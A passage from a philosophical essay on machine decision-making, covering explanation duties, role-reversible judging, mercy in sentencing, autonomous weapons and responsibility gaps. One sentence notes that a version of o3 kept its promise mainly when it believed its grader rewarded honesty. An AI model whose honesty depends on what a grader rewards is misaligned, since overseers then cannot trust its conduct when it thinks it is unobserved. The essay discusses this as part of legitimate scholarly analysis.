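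Reasons also lose some of their value if they are too easy to produce. *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), an article on the Australian public-law blog AUSPUBLAW, asks whether thinking is a duty that officials may not delegate, now that generative AI can write their justifications. An official who has to write her own justification may discover that she has no reasons for her decision. If she has a model write the reasons after she decides, they are no longer evidence that anyone considered the case.

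### Catherine Taylor's background checks

Catherine Taylor of Arkansas lost federal housing assistance because of a false background check. *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, a chapter of Rubel, Castro and Pham's book *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021), describes her case. The Red Cross had refused her a job after the company ChoicePoint reported that she faced a charge of intending to make and sell methamphetamine. The charge belonged to a different Catherine Taylor, in Illinois. ChoicePoint had the address and Social Security number that would have distinguished the two women, but its instant reports didn't use them, and the company refused to correct the mistake. Taylor then found errors at ten or more other companies. The company that checked her housing application added charges against a third woman, Chantel Taylor of Florida.

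Rubel and colleagues argue that Taylor suffered an *informational wrong* as well as material losses. People need information to act effectively on their values (*practical agency*) and to control their own beliefs and attitudes, and so make sense of their situation (*cognitive agency*). They therefore have a claim to an explanation even when it comes too late to change the result, though other considerations can defeat that claim.

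It took a person to find the housing error in Taylor's case, which seems to favor human deciders, but a person who simply read the report would have refused her too. Something similar happened to Carmen Arroyo, who wanted her son Mikhail to live with her after an accident left him unable to walk or speak. Mikhail had no criminal convictions, but a screening program reported, without giving details, that he had a disqualifying criminal record, and the manager of her apartment complex turned him away.

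Taylor needed software that compared Social Security numbers, and a quick way to make the companies correct their records. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes judging such a process by whether a person can see how to challenge a decision, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and a remedy that make sense. The test doesn't require a human reviewer, although having one may be the simplest way to meet it when software can't check its own records for errors.

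Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. A program is well calibrated in the statistical sense if, for example, 95 per cent of the people it flags with 95 per cent confidence have a criminal record. That alone wouldn't have protected Taylor, who would have been among the other 5 per cent. She also needed the decision-maker to take her denial seriously and check it.

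### Whether a machine could fulfil these duties

Suppose a machine that decides welfare applications reads a letter from Taylor saying that the drug charge belongs to someone else. It checks her Social Security number, deletes the charge, approves her application and explains what went wrong. If it had refused her for other reasons, it would have listed them all, and tests would have confirmed that those reasons produced the refusal. Taylor would then have no remaining complaint about how her evidence was treated or how the decision was explained. Present language models don't do all of this reliably, and the people who handled her records didn't either.

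Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, would deny that the machine had considered her at all. Keshet argues that a language model only maps inputs to probable outputs, so reasons don't guide what it produces and it doesn't own its outputs as commitments. The models in the persuasion experiment gave different verdicts when the arguments were better, but Keshet would not count that as being guided by reasons. *What we owe to decision-subjects* also includes duties of "agential consideration", which require more than a good decision rule. If fulfilling these duties takes an agent who can weigh someone's reasons, and Keshet is right about language models, a model could not fulfil them by itself.

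Taylor's case gives this view little support. She asked for a false charge to be corrected, and a machine that corrected it would have given her that. An official who fully understood her plight but left the charge in place would have failed her. Someone who still insists on an agent is asking for more than attention to the evidence and an answer to her arguments. This extra demand is close to the demand for recognition respect. Unless it is sound, the duties to consider a person's case and explain the result are reasons to prefer whichever decider, human or machine, carries them out better.

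## Reciprocity and mercy between judge and judged

A judge who sentences a burglar could go to prison for the same crime, but nobody could charge a machine with burglary, even if it could check every document in the burglar's file and answer each of her arguments. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, the law professors Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that a democracy should care about this difference. They expect the argument that humans catch errors machines miss to weaken as the technology improves, so they look for a lasting reason and find it in *role-reversibility*, the condition that judge and judged could have been in each other's place.

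Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In a democracy, citizens rule themselves, so a court's verdict should be a judgment that equals pass on one another.
2. A verdict has this character only if whoever reaches it could face the same process and suffer its consequences.
3. A machine could not.
4. Therefore, a machine's verdict is not an act of self-rule, even if it is more accurate than a human's.

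The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Tenants who vote to ban loud music after ten have to turn their own music down, but a landlord who lives elsewhere gives up nothing by imposing the same ban. The ban may be equally sensible in both cases, but only the tenants are governing themselves. Similarly, a juror who could be the next defendant has to accept for herself whatever standard she applies to this one. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think this gives judging a "there but for the grace of god" quality. They think this duty-based reason justifies keeping some judgments human even if machines come to produce better results in every respect.

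Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's model case is the criminal jury. Jurors are ordinary citizens who serve for one case, and any of them could later stand trial before a similar jury. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson don't claim that juries arose because of this role-reversibility, but they think it explains some of the jury's main features and is among the best reasons to keep it. Role-reversibility comes in degrees. A professional judge must obey the same laws as a juror but spends her career on the bench, so she is further from the defendant's position, and a machine is further still. However, most American defendants plead guilty without a jury trial, and a judge usually chooses the sentence.

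Brennan-Marquez and Henderson object to machine judges because machines cannot be judged themselves, not because of what machines are made of. They would accept robot judges once there are robot defendants, which would require courts that could try a machine and a machine with something to lose. Even then, a robot that feared deletion might understand three years in prison no better than a human judge understands deletion, so robots might be fit to judge only one another.

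### Immune judges and excluded defendants

Suppose a queen whom nobody may prosecute tries a thief under a just law and reaches the right verdict. Role-reversibility implies that something is still wrong, and many people would agree, but they may be objecting to her inherited power. An elected president who was immune from prosecution and tried burglars would be a better test. This also seems wrong, so it apparently matters that judges are subject to the law, even when voters chose them.

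A tourist accused of shoplifting in New York can't sit on an American jury, because jurors must be citizens. Children can't serve either, and federal courts exclude most people with felony convictions. If judge and judged each had to be eligible for the other's role, no jury could properly try any of these people. The principle is more plausible if it requires only that the judge could be a defendant. But the tourist has no share in making American law, so a verdict against her isn't an act of self-rule. If her objection to being judged by a machine is as good as a citizen's, it can't come from shared citizenship.

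Juvenile courts make it harder to say what exposure means, because no adult judge can still be tried as a 12-year-old. The judge was once 12 and could have been in the child's place, but the queen could also have been born into another family. Counting past or imagined exposure would therefore let the queen pass the test, while excluding it would make the juvenile judge fail. The best way to separate them is to ask whether the law gives the judge a special privilege, which the queen has and the juvenile judge doesn't. But then a machine may pass too, because no law favours it over the defendant.

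Legal exposure can also carry little actual risk. A judge from a wealthy suburb might sentence people for possessing drugs that her neighbours also use. Suppose the police catch one user in 2,000 in her suburb and one in 20 in the defendant's district. If she used drugs herself, her risk would be a hundredth of the defendant's. If actual risk is what counts, her verdicts are only slightly more democratic than a machine's. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that this is a reason to enforce the law evenly and to draw juries from the whole community. That is a good reply, but it means many existing courts fall well short of their ideal.

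### Afrouzi's reply

The legal scholar Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) accepts that human judges in a democracy must be open to judgment themselves, but argues in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that this formal ideal serves substantive ends, which AI judges might achieve in other ways. The ideal and its ends usually go together when judges are human, so nobody has needed to ask which of them matters.

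One such end is presumably that nobody should be above the law. An immune queen defeats that end because she is a person who outranks those she judges. A machine has no rank, and if every minister, police chief and former judge had to answer to it, they might be more exposed to the law than they are now. *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram 2022) makes the related argument that replacing an official's discretion with an automated system can make the people who come before her freer and more equal. It draws on theories that say people are free and equal when nobody dominates or outranks anyone else, and an official with discretion has power over those people.

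Another likely purpose of reciprocity is to give those who control punishment a reason to keep it humane. Legislators who adopted a sentencing machine would have this reason if they and their families could be sentenced by it, but not if they could exempt themselves or if a company could alter the machine without answering to voters. In either of those cases, whoever controlled the machine would have the queen's privilege. According to a review on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars discuss recent work, authoritarian legal systems are among the most enthusiastic about automated judgments.

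Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that self-rule sometimes means doing the thing oneself. Even if an opinion poll could perfectly predict an election, most citizens would still want to vote, because voting is how they govern and not just a way to find the right winner. Perhaps judging is similar. This would be a good reason to keep juries, in which citizens do the judging, but a weaker reason to keep professional judges. It would also make human judgment something citizens are entitled to take part in, rather than something a court owes the defendant.

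Afrouzi does reject AI judges in another paper, *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, on the ground that they rely on correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, rather than on the kind of rationale a valid judgment needs.

### Diagnosis and sentencing

Tasioulas also appeals to reciprocity when contrasting cancer diagnosis, where accuracy may be all that matters, with sentencing, where we would lose something by using a robot judge even if it were less biased than a human. He suggests that part of the loss would be the reciprocity among fellow citizens that is central to the rule of law.

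Reciprocity may explain the difference between diagnosis and sentencing, since it clearly has no role in diagnosis. A woman has no complaint if a male doctor detects her ovarian cancer, even though he can't get the disease himself. The stakes can't explain the difference, because a wrong diagnosis can kill. Nor can the idea that only diagnosis has a right answer, because Tasioulas thinks the contrast remains even if sentencing always has one too.

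A criminal sentence, unlike a diagnosis, uses the public's force against someone and blames them. Public health law separates force from blame, because a health authority can confine a woman with infectious tuberculosis without blaming her for anything. If the use of force requires a human decision, a machine could not order her confinement or sentence a burglar. If only blame requires one, a machine could order her confinement as long as it was accurate about the danger of infection. The second view seems closer to the truth, at least if the law confines everyone who is equally dangerous to others. She has more reason to want a fellow citizen to decide when officials must weigh her freedom against a small risk to her neighbours.

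Blame also explains why the tourist in New York could object to a robot judge. She isn't a fellow citizen of anyone in the courtroom, but the court condemns her just as it would a citizen. Tasioulas also says that machines don't share in human solidarity. That reason would apply to the tourist too, but it depends on common humanity rather than democracy.

### Whether a machine could show mercy

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) connect their principle to mercy in a second article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*. They argue that a judge who could have been the defendant finds it easier to be merciful, and that a humane legal system needs mercy. They conclude that mercy is impossible to automate, "even in principle".

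Tasioulas (2003), in *Mercy*, defines mercy as a form of charity towards wrongdoers that justifies punishing them less than they deserve. It differs from *equity*, which corrects a legal rule that would lead to injustice in a particular case. President Barack Obama was acting equitably, rather than mercifully, when he shortened the sentences of non-violent drug offenders because the punishment didn't fit the crime.

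Tasioulas gives the example of a woman who kills the man who has been abusing her. Suppose the court finds no justification or excuse. Her history still makes her less culpable than someone who kills for money, and this might reduce the sentence she deserves from 15 years to eight. The court can then consider her history again, this time as a reason for compassion. Nobody should have to live as she did, and most law-abiding people are lucky never to have faced such pressure to commit a crime. Mercy might reduce her sentence further, to four years.

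The court first asks how serious the woman's wrong was, and then whether it would be too harsh to insist on the full punishment she deserves. The abuse is relevant to both questions, so considering it in each is not counting it twice. To answer the second question, a merciful judge recognises the woman's misfortunes as ones the judge might have suffered too. That supports the link between role-reversibility and mercy.

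A machine might still be able to give the woman four years. Tasioulas thinks mercy has grounds that recur from case to case, such as a deprived upbringing or sincere repentance. Legal rules can include these grounds. Tasioulas notes that some sentencing guidelines make repentance a reason for leniency, and a machine could follow such guidelines. Legislators could even grant leniency without anyone judging individual cases. In *Mercy for the Masses*, Gershowitz (2024) proposes a default rule that would automatically and modestly shorten the sentences of large numbers of American prisoners.

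Whether this would count as mercy depends on the motive. On Tasioulas's account, a government that releases prisoners to relieve overcrowding is lenient but not merciful, because its main concern isn't the prisoners' plight. A machine has no such concern, so any mercy in its sentences would belong to the people who wrote its rules. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez may therefore be right that nobody can automate the virtue of mercy, but a machine could still impose the same sentences as a merciful judge.

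A machine would have most trouble when no rule fits. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of a lecture by Brennan-Marquez, describes mercy as undeserved by definition and as something legal rules can't fully explain. It concludes that mercy will be "far harder to automate", which is more modest than the 2023 claim and easier to defend.

Mercy also involves trust. A judge can't be sure that an offender's repentance is sincere, so when she shows mercy she takes a risk on him, partly because she hopes people can change. Programmers could set a machine to treat repentance as sincere in doubtful cases, and it would then release the same people, but an offender who wanted someone to trust him would know that nobody had.

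### Whether anyone has a right to mercy

Huq considers a person who wants a human to review a machine's decision in the hope of leniency rather than to correct an error. Huq replies that this hope is a poor basis for a right to a human decision, because mercy is discretionary and nobody is entitled to it. Huq adds that mercy has become rare even in criminal justice, where the case for it is strongest, and sees no reason to begin reviving it in cases decided by algorithms.

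The first point is correct but incomplete, because people can have a right to ask for something without having a right to get it. A job applicant isn't entitled to the job, but she can complain if the employer throws her application away unread. Tasioulas suggests that offenders similarly have a right to present a case for mercy, but not a right to mercy itself. A judge may have a duty to be merciful, because only a duty seems strong enough to override her duty to impose the deserved punishment. The offender would still have no right to mercy, because he can't demand that the community gamble on his sincerity.

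A right to present a case for mercy is useless if the decider can't grant mercy. Using a machine that can only impose fixed sentences would therefore violate the right, but so would using a judge bound by a mandatory minimum. A machine that could reduce sentences on grounds of mercy might satisfy the right. The argument from mercy rules out such a machine only if the offender is also entitled to compassion from whoever hears the case, a claim close to Susienka's demand for recognition respect.

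*Critical Mercy in Criminal Law* (2023) uses the term *critical mercy* for treating someone justly when unjust rules call for harsher treatment. Huq's reply does not apply to this kind of mercy, because people have a claim not to suffer unjust punishment and a defendant can therefore demand it as a right. Human judges may be better placed to provide it, because a machine built to apply the law will apply unjust laws as reliably as just ones. Its designers could let it depart from laws it calculated to be unjust, but few legislatures would want to give software that power. However, this is a practical reason to prefer a human, and it does not apply in the equal-output case.

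### Mercy shown unevenly

Suppose two women with the same history of abuse kill their abusers. One judge gives the first four years out of compassion, and a sterner judge in the same court gives the second the eight years she deserves. Has the court wronged the second woman?

One might say that the woman denied mercy wasn't wronged, because she received no more than she deserved. A creditor can likewise forgive one poor debtor and collect from another without wronging the second. But the creditor is giving up her own money, whereas a judge decides on the public's behalf and has a duty to punish. The philosopher Ross Harrison argues that the state must treat like cases alike, and that this leaves no room for mercy in its decisions. Tasioulas replies that mercy has grounds, so a judge who spares a repentant offender and punishes an unrepentant one isn't treating like cases differently. This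 is a good defence of mercy, but it doesn't justify treating these two women differently, because their grounds for mercy are identical.

Other critics reject mercy even when judges show it consistently. Jeffrie Murphy argues that mercy that departs from justice is unjust and therefore a vice. Tasioulas answers that justice is one value among several, and that when it conflicts with mercy, the just penalty is to some extent cruel. Gray (2024), in *Mercy in Context*, reports Dan Markel's objection that mercy undermines "a basic norm of reciprocity and fair dealing" for both victim and offender. This objection is awkward for Henderson and Brennan-Marquez because they defend human judges by appealing to both reciprocity and mercy.

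Role-reversibility may also make mercy more uneven. If judges are merciful when they can imagine themselves on trial, they will probably be more merciful to people who resemble them. A suburban judge may feel for a student who reminds her of her son and feel much less for a man from a district she has never visited. A machine would feel nothing for either, but it would treat them more fairly if it applied the same grounds for mercy to both.

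Mercy may be worth keeping even if judges grant it unevenly. In *American Mercy*, Osler (2026) finds complaints about federal clemency understandable but recommends remaking the process, because clemency softens harsh laws and gives prisoners hope. Courts could likewise publish the grounds on which judges show mercy and compare how often each judge accepts them. This would make mercy fairer but also easier to automate, because a machine could more easily match the sentences of judges who closely follow shared grounds. If judges follow no shared grounds, however, defendants have good reason to resent the differences between their sentences.

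A court could also divide the task along the lines of Tasioulas's example. A machine would set the sentence that each woman deserved, and a judge who had heard her plea could shorten it but not lengthen it. Neither woman would then serve more than eight years, but one might still serve less than the other because her judge was kinder.

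## Acting for moral reasons and answering for the decision

A judge who shortens a sentence out of kindness has a moral reason, and anyone who thinks the sentence too light can ask her to defend it. A machine might choose the same sentence without having any reasons of its own, and reprimanding it for a mistake would be pointless. Acting for moral reasons and answering for one's actions are parts of *moral agency*. Philosophers have discussed whether machines need moral agency mostly in the context of *autonomous weapons*, which select and attack targets without a human judging each one.

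### Arkin's case for lawful robots

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines might comply with the laws of war better than soldiers do. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of fear, anger or revenge, and they may shoot too early because waiting could get them killed. A robot has no such emotions and doesn't need to protect itself, so it could hold its fire until the target had been positively identified. Arkin also designed an "ethical governor", a program that checks each planned attack against the laws of war and blocks any that would break them.

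Arkin asks only that robots improve on the conduct of real soldiers. Schieman notes that Arkin relies on a US Army survey of troops who served in Iraq. In that survey, only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the Marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* calls the number of war crimes that troops admitted, or saw and did not report, "staggering".

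The survey shows that soldiers could do much better, but it doesn't show that robots would. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* warns against treating reliability as a simple measure. A weapon that almost never mistakes a truck for a tank in open desert might often mistake a farmer for a fighter in a village. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks that using autonomous weapons against insurgents, or against infantry in cities, is unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future. But Sparrow finds that the usual criticisms don't rule out restricted uses against certain kinds of target.

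If autonomous weapons became reliable enough, a government might have a duty to use them. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that this duty begins once the weapons comply with the laws of war as well as the average human-operated drone. They would then spare a country's own soldiers the risk of death, psychological harm and doing wrong.

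### Whether moral judgment follows rules

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, make two objections that they think no improvement in engineering could remove. The philosopher John Danaher's blog post *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) sets out the first in premises, which run roughly as follows:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if someone can write moral judgment down as a complete set of rules.
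2. Nobody can, because no set of rules captures it.
3. Therefore, a machine cannot exercise moral judgment.

The laws of war illustrate the second premise. They forbid attacks that would harm civilians excessively compared with the military advantage, but no rule specifies how many deaths would be excessive for destroying a bridge. The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1979 that any moral code, however subtle, will seem wrong in some cases if applied mechanically. Jonathan Dancy adds that the same fact can count differently in different situations. Carrying a rifle is usually evidence that a man is a fighter, but not where shepherds carry rifles to protect their flocks. Groff and Symons (2023) find that full moral virtue, as Aristotle describes it, is similarly hard to capture in an algorithm.

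Judging people may also depend on seeing them properly. In *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, van Grunsven (2026) argues that a judge must keep adjusting to the defendant as a particular person, and that anyone with a fixed picture of someone already misperceives them. Van Grunsven grants that humans often fail at this, such as when they treat autistic people's expressions as meaningless. A judge might mistake an autistic defendant's flat voice for a lack of remorse.

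The first premise is the weaker one. Danaher replied in 2015 that a machine could learn from sample cases without anyone writing down the principles, and modern language models do learn this way. Learning from examples doesn't guarantee good judgment, however. GPT-5 handled a vague legal standard well in the car-accident experiment, but the models in the kidney study often departed from the public's priorities. It now takes experiments, rather than an argument about rules, to tell whether a machine's choices will be good enough.

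Purves and colleagues distinguish three kinds of mistake. A weapon makes an empirical mistake if it takes a camera for a rifle, a practical mistake if it fires too late, and a moral mistake if it has all the facts but gives a child's life too little weight. They concede that machines might make fewer empirical and practical mistakes. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgment who still picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a machine without moral judgment that does so 5 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, the soldier would attack 150 more wrong targets than the machine.

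This objection fails in the equal-output case, in which the machine attacks exactly the targets a good soldier would. Purves and colleagues call it an objection of principle, but it is still a prediction that machines will choose badly. Someone who still holds it when the choices are identical must be objecting to how the machine makes them.

### Killing for the right reasons

The second objection of Purves and colleagues is about how the machine chooses:

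1. Anyone who decides to kill in war must do so for the right reasons, for example because the target is a fighter who threatens other people.
2. A machine cannot act for reasons, because it cannot take anything to be a reason.
3. Therefore, there is something wrong with letting a machine decide to kill, even if it always chooses correctly.

The first premise adapts the old just war principle that a country may go to war only with the right intention. Purves and colleagues apply this principle to individual combatants. They treat the conclusion as a pro tanto objection, which could be outweighed if the machine made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

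To support the first premise, they describe a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity. He obeys every order and attacks only lawful targets. Most people would be disturbed to learn why he enlisted, even though a soldier with better motives would have killed the same people.

This could mean that the racist is a bad man, rather than that his attacks are wrong. In a 1991 paper on self-defence, Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines a pilot asking whether he may bomb a munitions factory next to a children's hospital. She thinks it would be absurd to answer that it depends on his intentions, rather than on how much the factory matters and how many children would die. If Thomson is right, the racist's motives affect what we should think of him but not whether he may shoot.

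Even if motives do matter, the machine differs from the racist because it has no reasons, rather than bad ones. A closer comparison is a soldier who feels nothing about killing and cannot grasp why it matters, but follows the law exactly. Purves and colleagues think an army would be wrong to adopt a policy of recruiting such people. Part of our reluctance to send him must come from the fear that he will one day disobey. If we stipulate that he never will, the objection to sending him is much weaker.

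*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) replies that real soldiers don't always act for the right reasons either. It argues that an army should prefer a weapon that can't act for the wrong reason to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. Only an ideal army would have the advantage that Purves and colleagues describe. This reply is good if acting from hatred is worse than acting for no reason, which seems true.

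Landmines make the objection harder to accept. An ordinary mine explodes under anyone who steps on it. Suppose engineers build one that recognises soldiers and lets children pass. Purves and colleagues accept that the new mine faces an objection that the old one doesn't, because only the new mine chooses whom to kill and it does so without the right reasons, though they add that its benefits may outweigh the objection. But an army that had to use one of the two would have no reason to regret choosing the mine that spares children, and it would have a reason if the objection had much weight.

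A soldier who lays a mine has reasons for killing, even though the mine has none. If an autonomous weapon is also just a tool, the reasons that matter are those of the commander who sends it. If it is more than a tool because it really makes decisions, we need an explanation of why it can't make them for reasons. Purves and colleagues could say that the commander has reasons for the attack as a whole but not for killing the particular people who die. But the same is true of a gunner who shells a distant trench without knowing who is in it.

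Driverless cars raise the same difficulty. A car whose brakes have failed may have to steer towards one of two pedestrians, and it would choose between them without moral reasons. Few people think this is a serious objection to cars that crash less often than human drivers. A weapon's purpose is to kill, while a car will rarely have to make such a choice, but this difference explains only why the problem arises less often with cars, not why it seems to matter so little when it does. If greater safety is what justifies the car, a weapon that spared enough civilians would have the same justification.

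### Verdicts without reasons

The same worry applies to judges. In *Artificial Wisdom?*, Davis (2019) supposes that AI will become far better than humans at describing the law, predicting decisions and persuading people. Davis suggests that humans may still have a role because law requires moral judgment, which may require a first-person point of view that AI may be unable to have. But a machine that could perfectly predict what a wise judge would decide could produce her verdict without making a moral judgment of its own, which raises the question of whether that verdict would lack anything.

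Ebrahimi Afrouzi imagines two judges that decide cases by predicting what a human judge would write. A Martian predicts this exactly from the position of every particle, and a "syntax monster" predicts it from patterns of words in earlier texts. Each orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the Martian can describe only particles and the monster only word patterns, neither of which explains why he *ought* to pay. Ebrahimi Afrouzi sees the same defect in every AI judge.

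Tom still has an answer, because the monster's opinion matches the human judge's word for word. He might read in it that he borrowed the money and that the law requires him to repay it. He can check both points, and if they are true, he ought to pay, no matter who or what wrote the opinion. But he lacks a judge who ordered him to pay *because* he had borrowed the money.

The example also can't show that real AI systems lack reasons. In the Martian's universe, every word the human judge writes can be predicted from physics, yet she still rules against Tom because of his debt. So a person can act for reasons even if her behavior can also be explained in terms of particles. The monster has no reasons because Ebrahimi Afrouzi stipulates that it can only predict.

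Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, argues instead from the experience of the person who must make a moral decision. In one example, Adam must decide whether doctors should keep treating his father, who is in a coma. If they stop, his father's organs could save three people. If they continue, his father will probably live for another ten years in worse health. Adam follows the advice of an app trained on the work of professional ethicists, and sleeps well that night. Sparrow considers him shallow, unlike Brian, who sensibly uses an app to work out mortgage payments, because Adam has treated his own moral problem as if anyone could have solved it for him.

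Sparrow, following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, concludes that moral problems belong to particular people. Someone who decides wrongly may feel remorse for the rest of her life, whereas nothing is at stake for a machine in its decisions. The authority of moral advice also depends on who gives it. Advice from a woman who has faced the same choice has an authority that the same words would lack if printed on a tea towel.

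This explains what is wrong with Adam better than it explains what would be wrong with a sentencing machine. Adam's decision is personal because the patient is his father. Courts try to make sentencing less personal, since a defendant's punishment shouldn't depend on the judge's life story. Remorse is more relevant to sentencing, because a judge who might have to live with a terrible mistake has a reason to be careful. But if the machine is as careful as the judge, it lacks only the remorse, and that absence matters most after something has gone wrong.

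### Machines that respond to reasons

The most direct reply to Purves and colleagues is that machines could act for moral reasons. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, divides the ability to respond to moral reasons into three parts. An agent must notice the morally relevant facts, treat them as reasons for or against an action, and change its decision when those facts change. A weapon would meet these conditions if it noticed that an enemy had raised his hands, treated this as a reason not to fire, and would have fired if he had still been aiming his rifle.

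Semler argues that none of this requires *consciousness*, meaning subjective experience. The philosopher Carissa Véliz disagrees because she thinks an agent must feel the pull of moral reasons. Semler replies that feelings are how humans usually notice reasons, but not the only way. When people feel pulled equally in two directions and decide by thinking it through, we don't conclude that they ignored the reasons.

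Semler's argument is about what machines could be, and a machine can behave well without meeting her conditions. A weapon might hold its fire when an enemy surrenders only because its training rewarded this, much as the late version of o3 mostly kept its promise when it believed that its grader rewarded honesty. The surrender would then not be the weapon's reason. Researchers could test whether it is by changing the weapon's beliefs about its grader while the enemy's hands stay raised.

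Another possible requirement is the ability to question one's own goals. In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, Sparks describes moral judgment as stepping back from what one wants and asking whether it would be right. A machine that simply maximises a fixed reward can't do this, even if the reward came from copying human moral judgments. But Sparks sees no reason to think a machine with this ability is impossible.

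Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, distinguishes full moral agents from systems that are only "functionally moral". An army that cared only about results would need only functionally moral systems. Using full moral agents would meet the objection about moral reasons but raise another problem. *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* (Jenkins and Purves, 2016) discusses this problem. If the machines were conscious, they might have moral standing, and it might be wrong to build them to serve us. Sending such a machine to war could be as objectionable as conscripting a person.

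### Responsibility gaps

Soldiers who kill unlawfully can face a court martial. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy troops who have clearly surrendered, perhaps because it calculates that guarding them would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would be a war criminal, but it is unclear who is to blame for what the aircraft did. Andreas Matthias had described the general problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), which concerned machines that go on learning after they leave the factory. Together, their arguments run like this:

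1. A country may use a weapon only if someone can fairly answer for the unlawful killings it commits.
2. People can fairly answer only for what they could foresee and control.
3. The makers and commanders of a learning weapon can't foresee or control each of its choices.
4. The weapon can't answer for them either, because nobody can punish it.
5. Therefore, nobody can fairly answer for some of its killings, and a country may not use it.

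Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) focuses on punishment. When someone does serious harm, people want the guilty person to suffer the punishment they deserve. A manufacturer's insurance can compensate the victims' families, but paying compensation does not mean that anyone deserves prison. Danaher expects that as robots cause more harm, people will keep looking for someone to punish even when nobody deserves it. They may then punish scapegoats or lose faith in the law.

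The fourth premise may not hold for every machine. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a useful military robot would have to understand people's expressions of blame and respond appropriately. Responding to blame might improve the robot's behaviour, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks wrongdoers should suffer, unless the robot could suffer too.

### Who could answer for a weapon's mistake

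The usual reply is that the people who send a weapon can answer for sending it. They don't need to predict each mistake to be responsible, as long as they know how likely mistakes are. A man who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but he is still to blame for the bite. Likewise, a company is responsible for selling a weapon it hasn't tested properly, and a government is responsible for buying it.

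MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, compares sending a robot into battle with sending a soldier or a general. In each case, someone hands a task to an agent they will not directly control, and law and morality already have rules about when this is reasonable. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because the sender shares responsibility for a soldier's crime with the soldier but bears all the responsibility for what a robot does.

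Suppose a commander knows that her autonomous aircraft will attack surrendering troops on about one in 10,000 missions, while human crews will do so on about ten. If she uses the aircraft and it attacks surrendering troops, she can explain to the families that she chose the safer option. She took a reasonable risk and deserves no blame. Human crews would have killed more surrendering troops, but each crew that did so would have included someone who deserved to go to prison.

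Even though the commander can explain her decision, there is still a gap in responsibility. If she acts reasonably, nobody deserves blame, and if she is reckless, she still deserves less blame than a murderer. But if the first premise is an absolute requirement, it favours ten crimes with criminals to punish over one killing with nobody to punish. It is hard to believe the victims would want this. Simpson and Müller also deny that responsibility is the crucial question.

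Some accidents leave no one to blame but don't trouble us in this way. If engineers build a bridge to a sensible standard and an exceptional flood destroys it, the families of the dead may have no one to accuse. We accept this because the engineers took proper care and can show it. An army could treat a weapon's rare mistakes similarly, provided someone had set a defensible limit on them before the weapon's first mission.

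Sparrow comes close to accepting the usual reply in his later article, *Why machines cannot be moral*. He writes that designers or users become responsible for whatever a machine does in circumstances they couldn't anticipate. This makes their choice to use it more serious, and Sparrow thinks it may be a strong reason not to use AI when the stakes are high. The commander must then ask whether she is willing to answer for killings she can't foresee.

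### Victims' claims and incentives to take care

The first of two reasons to want an answerable person is duty-based. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow says that the least we owe our enemies is for someone to accept responsibility for their deaths. The families of the surrendering troops are entitled to have someone explain what happened, admit that it was wrong and try to make amends, even if a human pilot and a machine would have made the same mistake.

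A commander may be able to meet the families' claim without being a murderer, just as the head of a hospital can answer for a death caused by faulty equipment. The commander needs enough knowledge and authority to explain the decision and change what happens next. An army does not meet the claim by naming an operator who had no real chance to stop the attack. If nobody committed murder, no one can give the families a murderer to punish. They may want one, as Danaher says, but that doesn't mean the army owes them one.

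The other reason is outcome-based. People may take less care to prevent mistakes if nobody is held responsible for them. Suppose a manufacturer could spend $20 million on better sensors and so reduce unlawful killings from ten to five. If it pays nothing for these deaths, it saves money by leaving the weapon as it is. If it must pay $5 million for each death, the sensors save it $25 million in payments, which is more than they cost.

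Under *strict liability*, the law can impose this charge without deciding whether the manufacturer deserves blame. This addresses much of the outcome-based worry, although a rich company might treat the payments as a cost of doing business. It does less for the families, because a company can pay without admitting that anything was wrong.

### Whether responsibility gaps can be good

Lauritz Munch, Jakob Mainz and Jens Christian Bjerring argue in *The Value of Responsibility Gaps in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) that responsibility gaps can be valuable because it can be bad for a person to be responsible for wrongdoing. Having a machine make a decision that a human might have made wrongly can spare that person from becoming a wrongdoer. This is a reason to prefer machines, particularly where the risk of wrongdoing is high, though other reasons can outweigh it.

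Danaher had already suggested that handing tragic choices to machines could relieve people of a psychological burden, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two dying patients. Munch and colleagues' argument applies even when the choice isn't tragic and no one is distressed. A soldier who shoots a prisoner and feels nothing has still become a murderer, and on their view this is bad for him.

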